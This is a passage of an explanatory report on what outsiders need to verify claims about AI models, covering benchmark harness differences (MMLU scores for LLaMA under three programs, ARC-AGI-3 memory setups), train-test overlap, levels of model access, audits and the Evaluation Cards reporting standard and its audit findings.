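# Common evaluation standards and public disclosure of model details as conditions for verifiable AI research

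## What an outsider needs in order to check a claim about an AI model

Companies and researchers regularly claim in public that an AI model gets a certain score on a test, reasons like an expert, improved because of a new training technique, or is safe to release. People outside the organisation that built the model often cannot check these claims, because testers run the same test in different ways and get different numbers, and many developers keep the details of their models secret. Researchers have proposed two remedies. One is an evaluation standard, a set of agreed rules for how to run a test and what to record and report. The other is public disclosure of a model's design, data and training, which companies often refuse, citing competition, safety, trade secrets and legal risk. How much either remedy would help depends on the evidence a claim rests on.

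### How developers build a language model

A language model takes in text and calculates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A token is a word or a piece of one. Software then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The calculation runs through a network whose design, including its type, its size and how its parts connect, is called the model's architecture. Training sets the very large number of adjustable values in the network, which are called parameters or weights.

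The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, describes how developers build a model in stages. They first collect data from across the internet, filter out harmful material and remove duplicates. Data provenance means where this data came from, how the developer obtained it and how it was processed. In pre-training, developers train the model on billions or trillions of examples, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. This produces a base model with broad knowledge. Post-training refines it, partly through further training on selected examples and partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that people prefer or that a program can check, as in mathematics and code. The stages, with their objectives, settings and computing power, make up the training procedure.

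Real procedures have more steps than this outline. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes three rounds of training for the base model, the first on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by three rounds of post-training.

The public usually uses a model as part of a larger product. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content filters and web access. Someone who types a test question into ChatGPT is testing the whole system.

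### How testers produce a benchmark score

Developers mostly compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A harness is the software that gives those tasks to a model, sets its options and tools, and scores its answers. An evaluation is first-party if the developer runs it and third-party if someone independent of the developer does.

Even a simple benchmark requires the tester to make choices. GPQA-Diamond consists of 198 graduate-level science questions with four possible answers each. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research group that runs such tests independently, compares four public harnesses, the programs used to run the benchmark. They word the instructions differently, and some put a general message before the question. Their default temperature, which controls how readily the software picks a less probable token, is 0 in one harness,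 0.5 in two and 1.0 in the fourth. Each harness must also find the chosen letter in the model's reply, usually by matching a text pattern. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for one model, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. With so few questions, the differences were not statistically significant, and repeated runs of a single setup varied about as much.

The test setup can affect scores more when the model acts as an agent. The harness then includes a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and runs it step by step. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11% and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, by up to 15%. Scores also depend on how the tester accesses the model. Epoch AI found hosting firms that cut answers short or returned errors, and the developer MiniMax reported a gap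 of 23 percentage points on one benchmark between two programming interfaces to the same model. A score reported without these details therefore omits much of what another tester would need to reproduce it.

### Four kinds of claim about one model

Suppose a company releases a model called Heron and announces that it scored 82% on a benchmark of 500 chemistry questions. The company concludes that Heron reasons about chemistry like a graduate student, and credits a new reinforcement-learning technique with raising the score from 74%. It also says that it ran the benchmark on Heron only once, and that its own safety testers found that Heron gives no real help to someone making a chemical weapon.

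The 82% is a score claim. To check it, an outsider runs the 500 questions with the company's prompt, settings, tools and scoring rule, on the version of Heron that the company tested. The outsider does not need the architecture or the training data. Checks of this kind often produce scores close to the developer's. Epoch AI ran GPQA on models from 2023 to 2025 and found that most of the developers' own scores agreed closely with its results.

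Getting the same version of a model can be harder than getting the settings. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies update the models they host, sometimes without notice, and eventually retire them. It cites a test of recognising prime numbers on which the performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. Both of those GPT-3.5 versions have since gone offline, so nobody can rerun the test on them. A record of every question, test condition, response and mark would outlast the model. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that testers should publish such records by default, and offers a repository with more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models. With such a record for Heron, an outsider could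 recompute the 82% and look for faulty questions, though they would still have to trust that Heron wrote the answers.

The claim that Heron reasons like a graduate student is about ability, and the score supports it only if the test questions were not in Heron's training data. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, define this overlap as the extent to which the test data appears in the training data. Other researchers call it contamination. It can happen without any intent to cheat, because developers collect text from websites where benchmarks are public and may also store the questions that testers send to their services. Zhang and colleagues note that OpenAI reported strong results for GPT-4 on programming problems from the contest site Codeforces and said there was no contamination. GPT-4 was later found to solve ten out of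 ten problems from before 2021 but none of a set of more recent ones. Zhang and colleagues examined the main models of 30 developers and found that, as of September 2024, only nine developers had published enough for outsiders to judge the overlap.

Outsiders have some ways to work around missing data. They can give the model the start of a test question and see whether it completes the rest word for word, or check whether it assigns a suspiciously high probability to the questions in their published order. Zhang and colleagues consider these methods quite limited, partly because a developer could train a model not to reveal what it has memorised. Fresh questions, written after the training data was collected, are probably a better check, but they become unreliable when the next model comes out because it may have been trained on them. And if Heron got 65% on a fresh set, an outsider would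 still have to work out whether it had memorised the old questions or the new ones were harder.

Checking a claim about a model's ability also requires a benchmark that measures that ability. Psychologists call this property construct validity, and disclosure by the company would not supply it. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review of 445 language model benchmarks by Bean and colleagues. More than half had a contested definition of what they measured or no definition at all, and slightly under half came with no justification or evidence that they measured it. A shared harness does not help much either, because, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes, a benchmark can reproduce the same score while systematically leaving out parts of the ability.

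The company's statement about its new technique is a method claim. To check it, an outsider needs a baseline, meaning a second Heron made with the same data, settings and computing power but without the technique. They also need enough detail about the training procedure to confirm that nothing else changed. Machine learning research has a poor record on such comparisons. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) cites several studies in which new methods often did no better than older ones once researchers tuned the older ones with equal care or changed the random starting values. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2024) describes a line of work on measuring similarity in which researchers changed several components at once and credited the whole gain to the one they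 were proposing. If the training data is secret, an outsider also can't rule out that Heron's base model was already trained on the chemistry questions, in which case almost any further training might have brought out the answers.

The statements about the single run and the safety tests are claims about what happened inside the company. If the company had run the benchmark twenty times and published the best result, an outsider's rerun might give 80%, which is well within ordinary variation and wouldn't reveal the extra runs. Logs and records of computing use could reveal them. No finite number of harmless answers from Heron can establish the safety finding, though one harmful answer would count against it. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, make this point about any system that auditors can only query, unless the auditors add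 further assumptions. According to Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, public documents seldom give the precise conditions of an evaluation or show whether the company softened or withheld bad results. Even an honest result can stop being accurate when the company later relaxes a filter or gives the model a new tool.

### Reproducing and replicating

Reproducing a result means rerunning the same test or experiment from the published details and getting the same result. Replicating it means reaching a consistent result with new data or new code. Rerunning Heron's 500 questions in the company's harness would be a reproduction, while using 500 new questions or a new harness would be a replication. A successful reproduction supports the claim about the score but is weak evidence of the model's ability, because a model that has memorised the answers will give them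 again.

Researchers do not use "reproducible" and "replicable" consistently. *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (2021) compares definitions from six contexts and finds them incompatible. The Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body in computing, swapped its two definitions in 2020. Pineau and colleagues call a result "replicable" if it holds on new data and "robust" if it holds with new code, while Raff and colleagues count both as replication. When Raff and colleagues sorted 101 papers that described themselves in such terms, about two thirds concerned neither reproduction nor replication as the association defines them.

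The distinction matters in practice because it is difficult to replicate work from a written description alone. In an earlier study that Pineau and colleagues cite, Raff tried to re-implement 255 papers and succeeded with 63.5% of them. His success rate was 85% when the original authors helped and 4% when they did not reply. Authors who trusted their results may have been more willing to help, but the gap suggests that the papers left out a lot.

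### Levels of access

What an outsider can check also depends on what the developer lets them see. Four arrangements cover most cases.

| Access | What the outsider gets | What they could check about Heron |
|---|---|---|
| Online service only | Answers to their own inputs | The score, while that version stays online; ability in part, with fresh questions |
| Open weights | The trained parameters, the architecture and code to run the model | The score, on a copy that does not change; ability in part |
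| Fully open | Weights, training data, training code and intermediate versions | Also the overlap with the test and, with enough computing power, the method claim |
| Confidential inspection | Internal records and staff interviews, under a duty of secrecy | The single run and the safety tests, and other claims as far as the agreed access reaches |

An online service may add hidden instructions, filters, web search or a calculator, so a tester cannot tell how much of a score belongs to the model itself. Michaelov and colleagues conclude that such services are generally unsuitable for research that evaluates or compares models. They make exceptions for showing that something is possible and for one-off solutions that people can verify directly, such as a mathematical proof. Open weights remove the uncertainty about the version and hidden additions, but they do not reveal the training data,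 a limitation that the word "open" can obscure. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) notes that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, accepts a sufficiently detailed description of the training data in place of the data itself, and that this remains contested.

A confidential inspector may see records that no public release contains, but everyone else gets only the inspector's conclusion. Casper and colleagues describe ways to limit leaks: an interface that lets inspectors run their programs without copying the model's weights, a secure room on the company's premises, and confidentiality contracts like those of financial auditors. Brundage and colleagues set out four levels of audit. At the lowest, auditors spend a few weeks or months testing several versions of a system, with a little non-public information. At the next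 level, they also see samples of training and testing logs, records of computing use and part of the training data, interview people across the company, and rerun some of its internal evaluations. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged the two highest levels, which aim to catch deliberate deception, not yet feasible.

### Earlier documentation standards

Proposals for standard documentation are older than most of the models now in use. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) borrowed the idea from the electronics industry, where every component comes with a sheet describing its characteristics. They asked the makers of a dataset to explain why they created it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, what uses suit it, and how they will distribute and maintain it. They also warned that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains.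 *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) asked developers to document a model's version and type, intended uses, performance measures, evaluation data, training data and ethical considerations, with only minimal information on training data where more was not possible. Companies still use model cards, or system cards, to describe a model and report its tests. In 2019, the machine learning conference NeurIPS required a reproducibility checklist with all 6,743 papers submitted. The checklist asked how authors had divided their data for training and testing, what range of settings they had tried, how they ran their experiments and whether they reported error bars. The share of accepted papers with a link to code rose from 50% to 75% in a year, but sharing code stayed voluntary. Joelle Pineau, who helped introduce the checklist, wrote for Meta AI (2019) that "No one is demanding that a company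 release all its proprietary code and data." In *REFORMS*, Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues (2024) later published a 32-item checklist for scientists in any field who use machine learning. Evaluation Cards have since addressed how benchmark results are reported, and the Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on what they disclose.

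## One model, several scores: MMLU in 2023 and ARC-AGI-3 in 2026

A benchmark's name identifies the tasks, but a score also depends on how the tester words them, what the test software (the harness) lets the model remember and use, and how the harness marks the answers. In 2023, three programs gave Meta's model LLaMA-65B scores from 49% to 64% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with one harness and 100% with another on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games.

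### Three ways to mark a multiple-choice question

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) tests models with four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. In 2023 it was one of four tests on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Users noticed that LLaMA, the top model on the leaderboard, had a much lower MMLU score there than in Meta's own paper. In a discussion thread titled *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, one user blamed a fault in how the leaderboard's testing software, or harness, split text into tokens. The user estimated that a later version of the harness would add about five points to the LLaMA models' scores.

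Hugging Face's own investigation, *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, found a larger difference. Meta had adapted the original test code from the University of California, Berkeley team that created MMLU. The leaderboard used a harness from EleutherAI, a non-profit research lab. Stanford University had a third program, HELM. Hugging Face ran all three on eight models, six of which appear here.

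| Model | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

All three programs gave the model five solved examples before each question, and their prompts differed slightly. The original code and HELM named the subject in an opening line. The EleutherAI harness left out that line and put the word "Choices" above the options. The programs differed much more in how they determined which answer the model had given.

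Hugging Face reproduces an MMLU question about how glucose gets into a muscle cell. The correct option, A, is that proteins called GLUT4 carry it in. Option B is that it enters only when insulin is present. Option C is that the enzyme hexokinase carries it in, and option D is that a different kind of transporter does. The prompt ends with "Answer:". As an invented example, suppose the model gives a 20% probability to "A" as the next token, 15% to "B", 5% each to "C" and "D", and 30% to the word "Glucose".

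The original code compares only the probabilities of the four letters. "A" has the highest of the four, so the model's answer is marked correct.

HELM has the model write its answer and compares the text with the expected letter. If the software picks the most probable token, the model writes "Glucose" and gets no point, even though it gave A a higher probability than the other three options.

The January 2023 version of the EleutherAI harness compared the probabilities of the full answers, each made up of the letter and the text after it. The probability of a full answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose the model gives the text of answer A a probability of 0.1%, because "GLUT4" is a rare string, and the text of answer B a probability of 1%. Answer A then comes to 0.20 × 0.001 = 0.0002 and answer B to 0.15 × 0.01 = 0.0015, so the harness records B and the model gets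 no point. In practice, the software adds the logarithms of the token probabilities, because the products become too small to handle accurately. The tester can divide this sum by the number of tokens to correct for the length of the answers, which can change the result again.

The five solved examples make stray answers like "Glucose" less likely, which is probably why the original code and HELM gave LLaMA-65B almost the same score. The EleutherAI harness scored that model about 15 points lower, but it scored GPT-NeoX-20B about seven points higher than the other two programs, which had put it close to the 25% expected from guessing. The harness also ranked Falcon-40B above LLaMA-65B, reversing their order under the other two programs. Because the scores shifted in both directions, adding a fixed correction could not have converted one kind of MMLU score into another.

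Because the prompts and the marking changed together, these results don't show how much each contributed. In later experiments, reported in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues found that small changes to multiple-choice benchmarks, such as reordering the options or changing how the answer is selected, could move a model up to eight places in a ranking.

Hugging Face did not name a best method. Comparing the probabilities of the four letters tended to produce the highest scores, but it helps the model by ruling out every other reply, so a higher score does not necessarily show more ability. It also requires access to those probabilities, which companies do not always give for models they host. Reading generated text works with any model, but it marks down correct answers that are phrased in an unexpected way.

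Contributors to the EleutherAI harness then rewrote its MMLU code to match the original, and Hugging Face began rerunning every model on the leaderboard. An MMLU score produced by the harness before this change may therefore not be comparable with one produced after it. Comparability was still a problem a year later, when Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) introduced a separate MMLU leaderboard with standardised prompts. Stanford published every prompt the models received and every prediction they made.

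### What GPT-6.2 Astra could remember between moves

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit. The model sees each frame of a game as text and chooses an action. It receives no instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. The foundation tested about 500 members of the public and, for each level, used the median number of actions among those who finished it as the human baseline.

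Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the foundation's Standard harness and 100% with its Provider Adapter. The harnesses differed in what they carried over from one move to the next, which matters a great deal in a long game.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, written about the previous version of the model, explains the two setups. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface. A model chooses what notes to write and has to rely on them later. The Provider Adapter uses memory features that the model's developer designed. For OpenAI's models, it preserves private reasoning between requests, in a form the testers can't read, and uses compaction, which replaces older parts of a long conversation with a summary.

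OpenAI had argued for such a setup in July. According to its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and compaction for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

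The foundation's own tests of GPT-6 Astra in September support the same conclusion. With the Standard harness, the score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on the reasoning setting, which controls how much reasoning the model does before it acts. With the adapter, the score was between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting, even with reasoning turned off. The adapter runs also cost less, at roughly $17,000 to $23,000 each, compared with $26,000 to $50,000 for the Standard harness. It seems that the model could solve nearly all the games and that much of its work under the Standard harness went into recovering what it had already worked out.

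The 70.3% measures how well GPT-6.2 Astra plays when its own notes are its only link to its earlier thinking. The Standard harness therefore also tests how well the model writes notes. The 100% measures the combined performance of the model and OpenAI's memory software.

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness mainly because giving every model the same interface makes it easier to attribute differences in scores to the models. The foundation also believes that a future system with general, human-level intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions. OpenAI replies that it trains its models to work with their past reasoning available, as it is in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex. A harness that discards this reasoning tests the models under conditions that OpenAI's customers don't encounter. A poorly equipped model's score is also misleadingly low for anyone who wants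 to know what the model could do for a skilled user, whether they want to use it or guard against it.

Testing every model through the same interface still favours one company if the interface suits that company's training methods better than its competitors'. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a disagreement over whether the foundation had used an older OpenAI-style interface that lacked some newer features.

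Adapted setups have a different weakness. Each company supplies its own memory features, so adapter scores compare combinations of model and software. The choice of setup can change which model ranks first. With the Standard harness, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%, well ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. In ARC Prize's *Results*, a summary list whose figures match the adapter scores where both are known, GPT-6.2 Astra has 100% and Fable 5.2 has 97.72%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% with the Standard harness and 97.5% with the adapter. The three models' adapter scores are within three points of each other, which makes the models hard to rank, while their Standard scores span more than 30 points.

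Since September the foundation has committed to reporting both kinds of score and labelling them, which seems the right solution, provided other people keep the labels when they repeat the numbers. Often they don't keep them. OpenAI's launch announcement for the earlier model, *GPT-6 Astra*, said that it "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the same model scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard software. Comparing the 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the official leaderboard in July gives a jump of 92 points, but part of that came from the change of harness. If the foundation didn't alter its standard setup in between, the like-for-like rise was about 55 points, which is still very large.

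### One correct answer or several

Even when two testers agree on the prompt, the memory and the marking, they can score repeated attempts differently. A model usually picks its tokens with some randomness, so it may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. If it has a 70% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, it will succeed at least once in five attempts 99.8% of the time (1 − 0.3⁵), but on all five only 17% of the time (0.7⁵). A tester could report 70%, 99.8% or 17% for the same behaviour.

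*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark by researchers at Google, shows how the scoring rule can change current models' scores. Its 544 prompts, some with images, are elementary tasks that people solve easily. They form 136 families of four, so that a tester can check whether a model that handles one version of a task also handles close variants. The 18 models tested could solve nearly every task in at least one of several tries, but their results were substantially inconsistent across repeated tries and small changes to a task. Counting the best of several tries would therefore give them near-perfect scores, while requiring consistency would give them clearly lower ones.

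Part of the difference between two such rules is arithmetic. A model that has a 97% chance on each of four versions, with independent errors, gets all four right 89% of the time (0.97⁴). If it must pass each version twice, the figure falls to 78%. Real errors are not independent. A model that misreads a picture once is likely to misread it again, and errors clustered on a few tasks lower the consistency score less than independent errors would. In *Humanity's First Exam*, the inconsistency was concentrated in basic visual perception, and giving the models more time to think helped little.

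Which figure is more useful depends on the purpose. If a person can check the answers and keep a good one, as with a proof or code that has tests, one success in several tries may be enough. A company that lets a model process invoices unattended needs to know how often the model gets every one right.

### The standard error of a score

A benchmark is a sample of the tasks that its makers could have written, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different score. The standard error estimates the size of this variation. For a benchmark where each task is simply right or wrong, it is

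√(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the share of tasks the model gets right and n is the number of tasks. The formula follows from treating each task as an independent draw that comes out as 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. One such draw has a variance of p(1 − p), and averaging n of them divides the variance by n.

A model that gets 70% on 100 independent tasks has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/100), or about 4.6 percentage points. The usual 95% range is about two standard errors either side of the score, from 61% to 79%. If a competitor scores 75% on the same tasks, its lead could easily be luck, although comparing the two models task by task would normally be more precise than comparing their totals. Halving the standard error requires four times as many tasks. Heron's 82% on 500 chemistry questions has a standard error of 1.7 points, so a rerun that gave 80% would not cast doubt on it.

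The formula assumes that the tasks are independent. The four prompts in a family of *Humanity's First Exam* are variants of one task, so a model that fails one will often fail the others. For a hypothetical score of 97%, the formula gives 0.7 points if all 544 prompts count as separate tasks and 1.5 points if only the 136 families do. The true value probably lies between them. Running the same questions many times averages out the randomness in the model's answers but doesn't reduce the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

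The formula also gives zero for a score of 100%, but a perfect score does not make it certain that the model will never fail. ARC-AGI-3 needs a different calculation because its scores measure efficiency rather than simply counting right answers.

More importantly, the standard error doesn't measure the effect of the setup. MMLU has about 14,000 test questions, so the standard error of LLaMA-65B's score was only about 0.4 points. The gap between the scores from the different programs was more than 30 times as large. A tester who reported 48.8% plus or minus 0.4 would have stated the sampling error correctly but still misled anyone who compared the figure with Meta's.

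### Settings to fix or record

A standard would have to cover at least seven things, several of which published scores often omit.

| Setting | What a tester would report |
|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version, the date of the test, the way the tester accessed the model and its reasoning setting |
| Prompt | The full wording, including general instructions, solved examples and the order of the options |
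| Tools | Any search, code execution or other software, and what the harness carries over between steps |
| Token limit | The maximum length of the conversation and of the answers, and what happens when the model reaches it |
| Number of tries | How many attempts the model had, and whether the score counts one, the best, the average or all of them |
| Scoring rule | How the software identifies an answer and awards points, with the version of the harness |
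| Uncertainty | The number of independent tasks, the standard error and how the tester calculated it |

A standard can set the same prompt, number of tries and scoring rule for everyone with little loss, at least on simple question-and-answer tests. Tools, memory and code execution are harder to standardize, because developers build models to work with particular software. The foundation also ran GPT-6 Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, where the model wrote its own maze solvers and planning programs. It warned that this measured the combined performance of the model and its tools. The foundation's human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

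The foundation's testing policy is an example of how to record such choices. For each model, ARC Prize writes a configuration file with the model's name, reasoning level and token limits. It leaves tools off unless the file declares them, and it publishes the harness code and replays of the games. Each score comes from a single run, so readers cannot tell from it how much a second run would differ. The policy also caps the cost of a run at $10,000, but every reported GPT-6 Astra run exceeded that limit.

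An outsider still can't repeat the headline test exactly, because the foundation keeps the test's games private so that developers can't train on them. It offers a separate public set, but those games are harder. When the foundation verifies an outside entry, it treats scores on the two sets as in good agreement if they differ by no more than 15 points.

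## Evaluation Cards: writing a common reporting standard and applying it

A tester could describe most of the settings that changed the MMLU and ARC-AGI-3 scores in less than a page, but testers have no common rule for doing so. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) proposes one and compares a large collection of published results with it. The project belongs to the EvalEval Coalition, whose members come from universities, companies and non-profits. An Evaluation Card is a web page that brings together published information about a benchmark, a model and the test of that model on that benchmark. Software fills in most of the card from existing databases, because few people adopted earlier forms and checklists that had to be completed by hand.

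### From 730 recommendations to 28 fields

The coalition began with a systematic literature review and registered its plan in advance. From 748 candidates, it kept 52 papers, published between 2020 and 2025, that proposed practices, frameworks or reporting standards for evaluating AI. Two reviewers independently extracted and coded 730 recommendations, noting when, where, how and why each one applied. They agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.87 to 0.90 where each recommendation received a single label (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). The coalition then sorted the recommendations into five stages.

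| Stage | What the evaluator would report |
|---|---|
| Design | The goal, the ability that the test is meant to measure, how the makers wrote the tasks, and evidence that the test is valid |
| Before execution | The protocol, scoring rules, held-out data, pilot runs, baselines and precautions against contamination |
| Execution | Logs, settings, any changes during the run, and the analysis |
| Lifecycle | Access to the data, later use and maintenance |
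| Reporting and publication | The results, an account of the process, and what others need to reproduce it |

Many of the recommendations concern decisions that are not publicly documented, such as a pilot run or a change of plan halfway through. These are left to other systems, such as preregistration, where researchers publish their plan before they run the test. The form's 28 fields cover only items likely to appear in a published document. A card would therefore not reveal that the company behind Heron had run its benchmark twenty times and published the best result.

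The coalition also interviewed 12 people who run or use evaluations between February and April 2026, although the paper gives the number as ten in places. Nearly all the technical evaluators wanted to know whether they could rerun a test, and all the policy participants wanted to know who had reported the score. The interviewers found participants through their own contacts, and most participants worked in North America, so the interviews may have missed people with more critical views.

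### The path of one score

Leaderboards usually list a model, a benchmark and a score. Reuel and colleagues replace this with a path of five levels and trace several examples through their system. In one, Stanford researchers had tested the November 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o on HELM Capabilities, a set of five benchmarks. A single record held the average score, 0.634, and a score for each benchmark, including 0.713 on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU.

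The software first splits the record into six results and marks the average as a summary, which keeps it out of rankings across the whole collection. It then matches the names, because different sources may call the same model "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" or "OpenAI GPT-4". It files this result under GPT-4o, with the version's date beside it, and puts the benchmark under the same entry as other organisations' MMLU-Pro scores. It keeps HELM's name for the metric, "COT correct", because HELM counts the answers a model gets right after writing out its reasoning, and other testers may not ask for the reasoning. The score then has the following path.

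| Level | Meaning | GPT-4o's score |
|---|---|---|
| Family | A group of related benchmarks | HELM |
| Composite | A named collection that presents several benchmarks together | HELM Capabilities |
| Benchmark | A set of tasks with a scoring method | MMLU-Pro |
| Split | Part of a benchmark, such as one subject | None given |
| Metric | The scoring rule | Correct answers after written reasoning |

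The record still lists the harness version and the hosting service as unknown, and it contains no temperature or token limit. The software took the score from a summary file for Stanford's leaderboard, but Stanford also releases much more detailed records of HELM runs, where a reader might find some of the missing settings.

The levels don't seem settled yet. The EvalEval Coalition's *Quickstart* guide treats MMLU-Pro as a composite within an MMLU family, so a claim about a "family" could cover different tests depending on which scheme a reader follows.

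### How the four signals work

The reproducibility signal is a yes-or-no check on each combination of model, benchmark and metric. A result passes if its record contains the temperature and the maximum number of tokens. For agent tests, the record must also contain the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. This is a low bar, since a result can pass even when nobody outside the testing team knows the prompt. The site's plain-language view is also slightly imprecise, because a missing token limit can produce the sentence "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

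Completeness measures how much of the 28-field form has an entry for a given benchmark. A filled field counts as 1 and an empty one as 0, while a field with four parts, two of them filled, counts as 0.5. The benchmark's score is the average:

C = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₂₈)/28.

Provenance shows whether a score came from the developer, an independent party or both working together, and whether anyone else has reported the same result. The card also lists risks associated with the benchmark.

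Comparability applies when a combination has at least two reported scores. The software raises a flag if

(highest score − lowest score)/(length of the metric's scale) > 0.05.

On a scale from 0% to 100%, this means a gap of more than five percentage points, which the conflicting MMLU scores for LLaMA-65B easily exceed. The software compares scores across one party's setups, and separately across different parties.

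### What the audit found

Reuel and colleagues applied the signals to 101,955 results that 30 organisations had contributed, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. The percentages in their main findings are calculated from different units, so they are easy to misread if the units are left out.

| Signal | Unit | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric | 96.5% lack at least one basic setting |
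| Completeness | 635 benchmarks | The median benchmark is 10.7% complete |
| Provenance | 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark | 98.2% have a single reporting party |
| Comparability | 181 groups of scores from more than one organisation on the same metric | 51.9% differ by more than the 5% threshold |

The token limit was missing for 95.6% of the combinations and the temperature for 93.9%. The evaluation plan and limits were missing for every agent test. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark with scores from both developers and independent evaluators, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the independent records contained 16.6% of them on average.

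These figures describe only what reached the database. A setting can be public but missing from the record, as with GPT-4o, and one that a company mentions in a footnote to a long report could easily be missed too. The audit is therefore good evidence that readers can't rerun most results from the records in leaderboards and databases, but weaker evidence that developers never disclose their settings.

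The median completeness of 10.7%, or about three of the 28 fields, probably reflects how many benchmarks one program covers more than how much care benchmark makers take. Much of the form depends on Auto-BenchmarkCards, which uses a language model to write documentation from a benchmark's paper and repository, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching entry from it. Among the benchmarks on GPT-5's page, those with an entry were 93% complete and the others 11%, close to the overall median. MMLU-Pro has 26 of its 28 fields filled, but 98% of the 5,079 results reported on it lack a basic setting.

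When only one party has reported a score, that party is usually not the developer. Of the 213 results for GPT-5, 186 came from independent parties. Scores that came only from the developer were most common on agent benchmarks, at 15.1%, and rare on safety benchmarks, at 0.8%. In most cases, there is no second score to compare with the one available.

Where several organisations had reported on the same metric, 94 of the 181 groups of scores (51.9%) differed by more than the threshold. For GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, three organisations reported scores from 84.7% to 98.9%. However, only 7.2% of all pairs with more than one reporting party showed such a difference. There were about 900 of these pairs but only 181 groups with scores on the same metric, so most pairs seem to have had no comparable scores. The 51.9% therefore describes a small and probably unrepresentative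 sample, and does not mean that half of all published scores are unreliable.

Some of the differences may also come from errors in matching names. In a check of 200 names of each kind, the software identified 98.3% of models correctly, but only 86.7% of metrics and 77.4% of benchmarks. If it treats two different tests as one, their scores will appear to conflict. In one of the paper's examples, "Llama 3.2" has scores of 20.9% and 61.8% on MMLU-Pro, but Meta uses that name for models of several sizes, so the two scores may belong to different models.

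The uniform threshold is another weakness because it ignores random variation. On a 30-question test, two extra correct answers raise the score by 6.7 points and trigger the flag, although a rerun could easily produce them by chance. On a test as large as MMLU, a four-point gap would almost certainly reflect a real difference in the model or setup, but the software would not flag it.

The collection is not a random sample of published results either. It contains what people submitted or what the coalition's software collected, and it overrepresents English-language benchmarks and large, advanced models. A later snapshot on the project's home page, EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, covered 134,652 combinations, of which 78% lacked at least one setup item. The coalition appears to have changed the list of items since the audit, so this figure is not evidence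 that reporting has improved. The coalition now asks developers for the reasoning budget, the harness version, the test set and the number of attempts, among other things (EvalEval Coalition, *A reporting layer for AI evaluations*).

None of the signals measures how good a test is. A benchmark could have every field filled and still contain wrong answers or questions that models saw in training. Precautions against contamination have no dedicated field and appear only as free text, which doesn't affect the completeness score. Reuel and colleagues expect some developers to present good documentation as evidence of rigour, which is partly why they avoid grades and pass marks.

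### What other projects standardise

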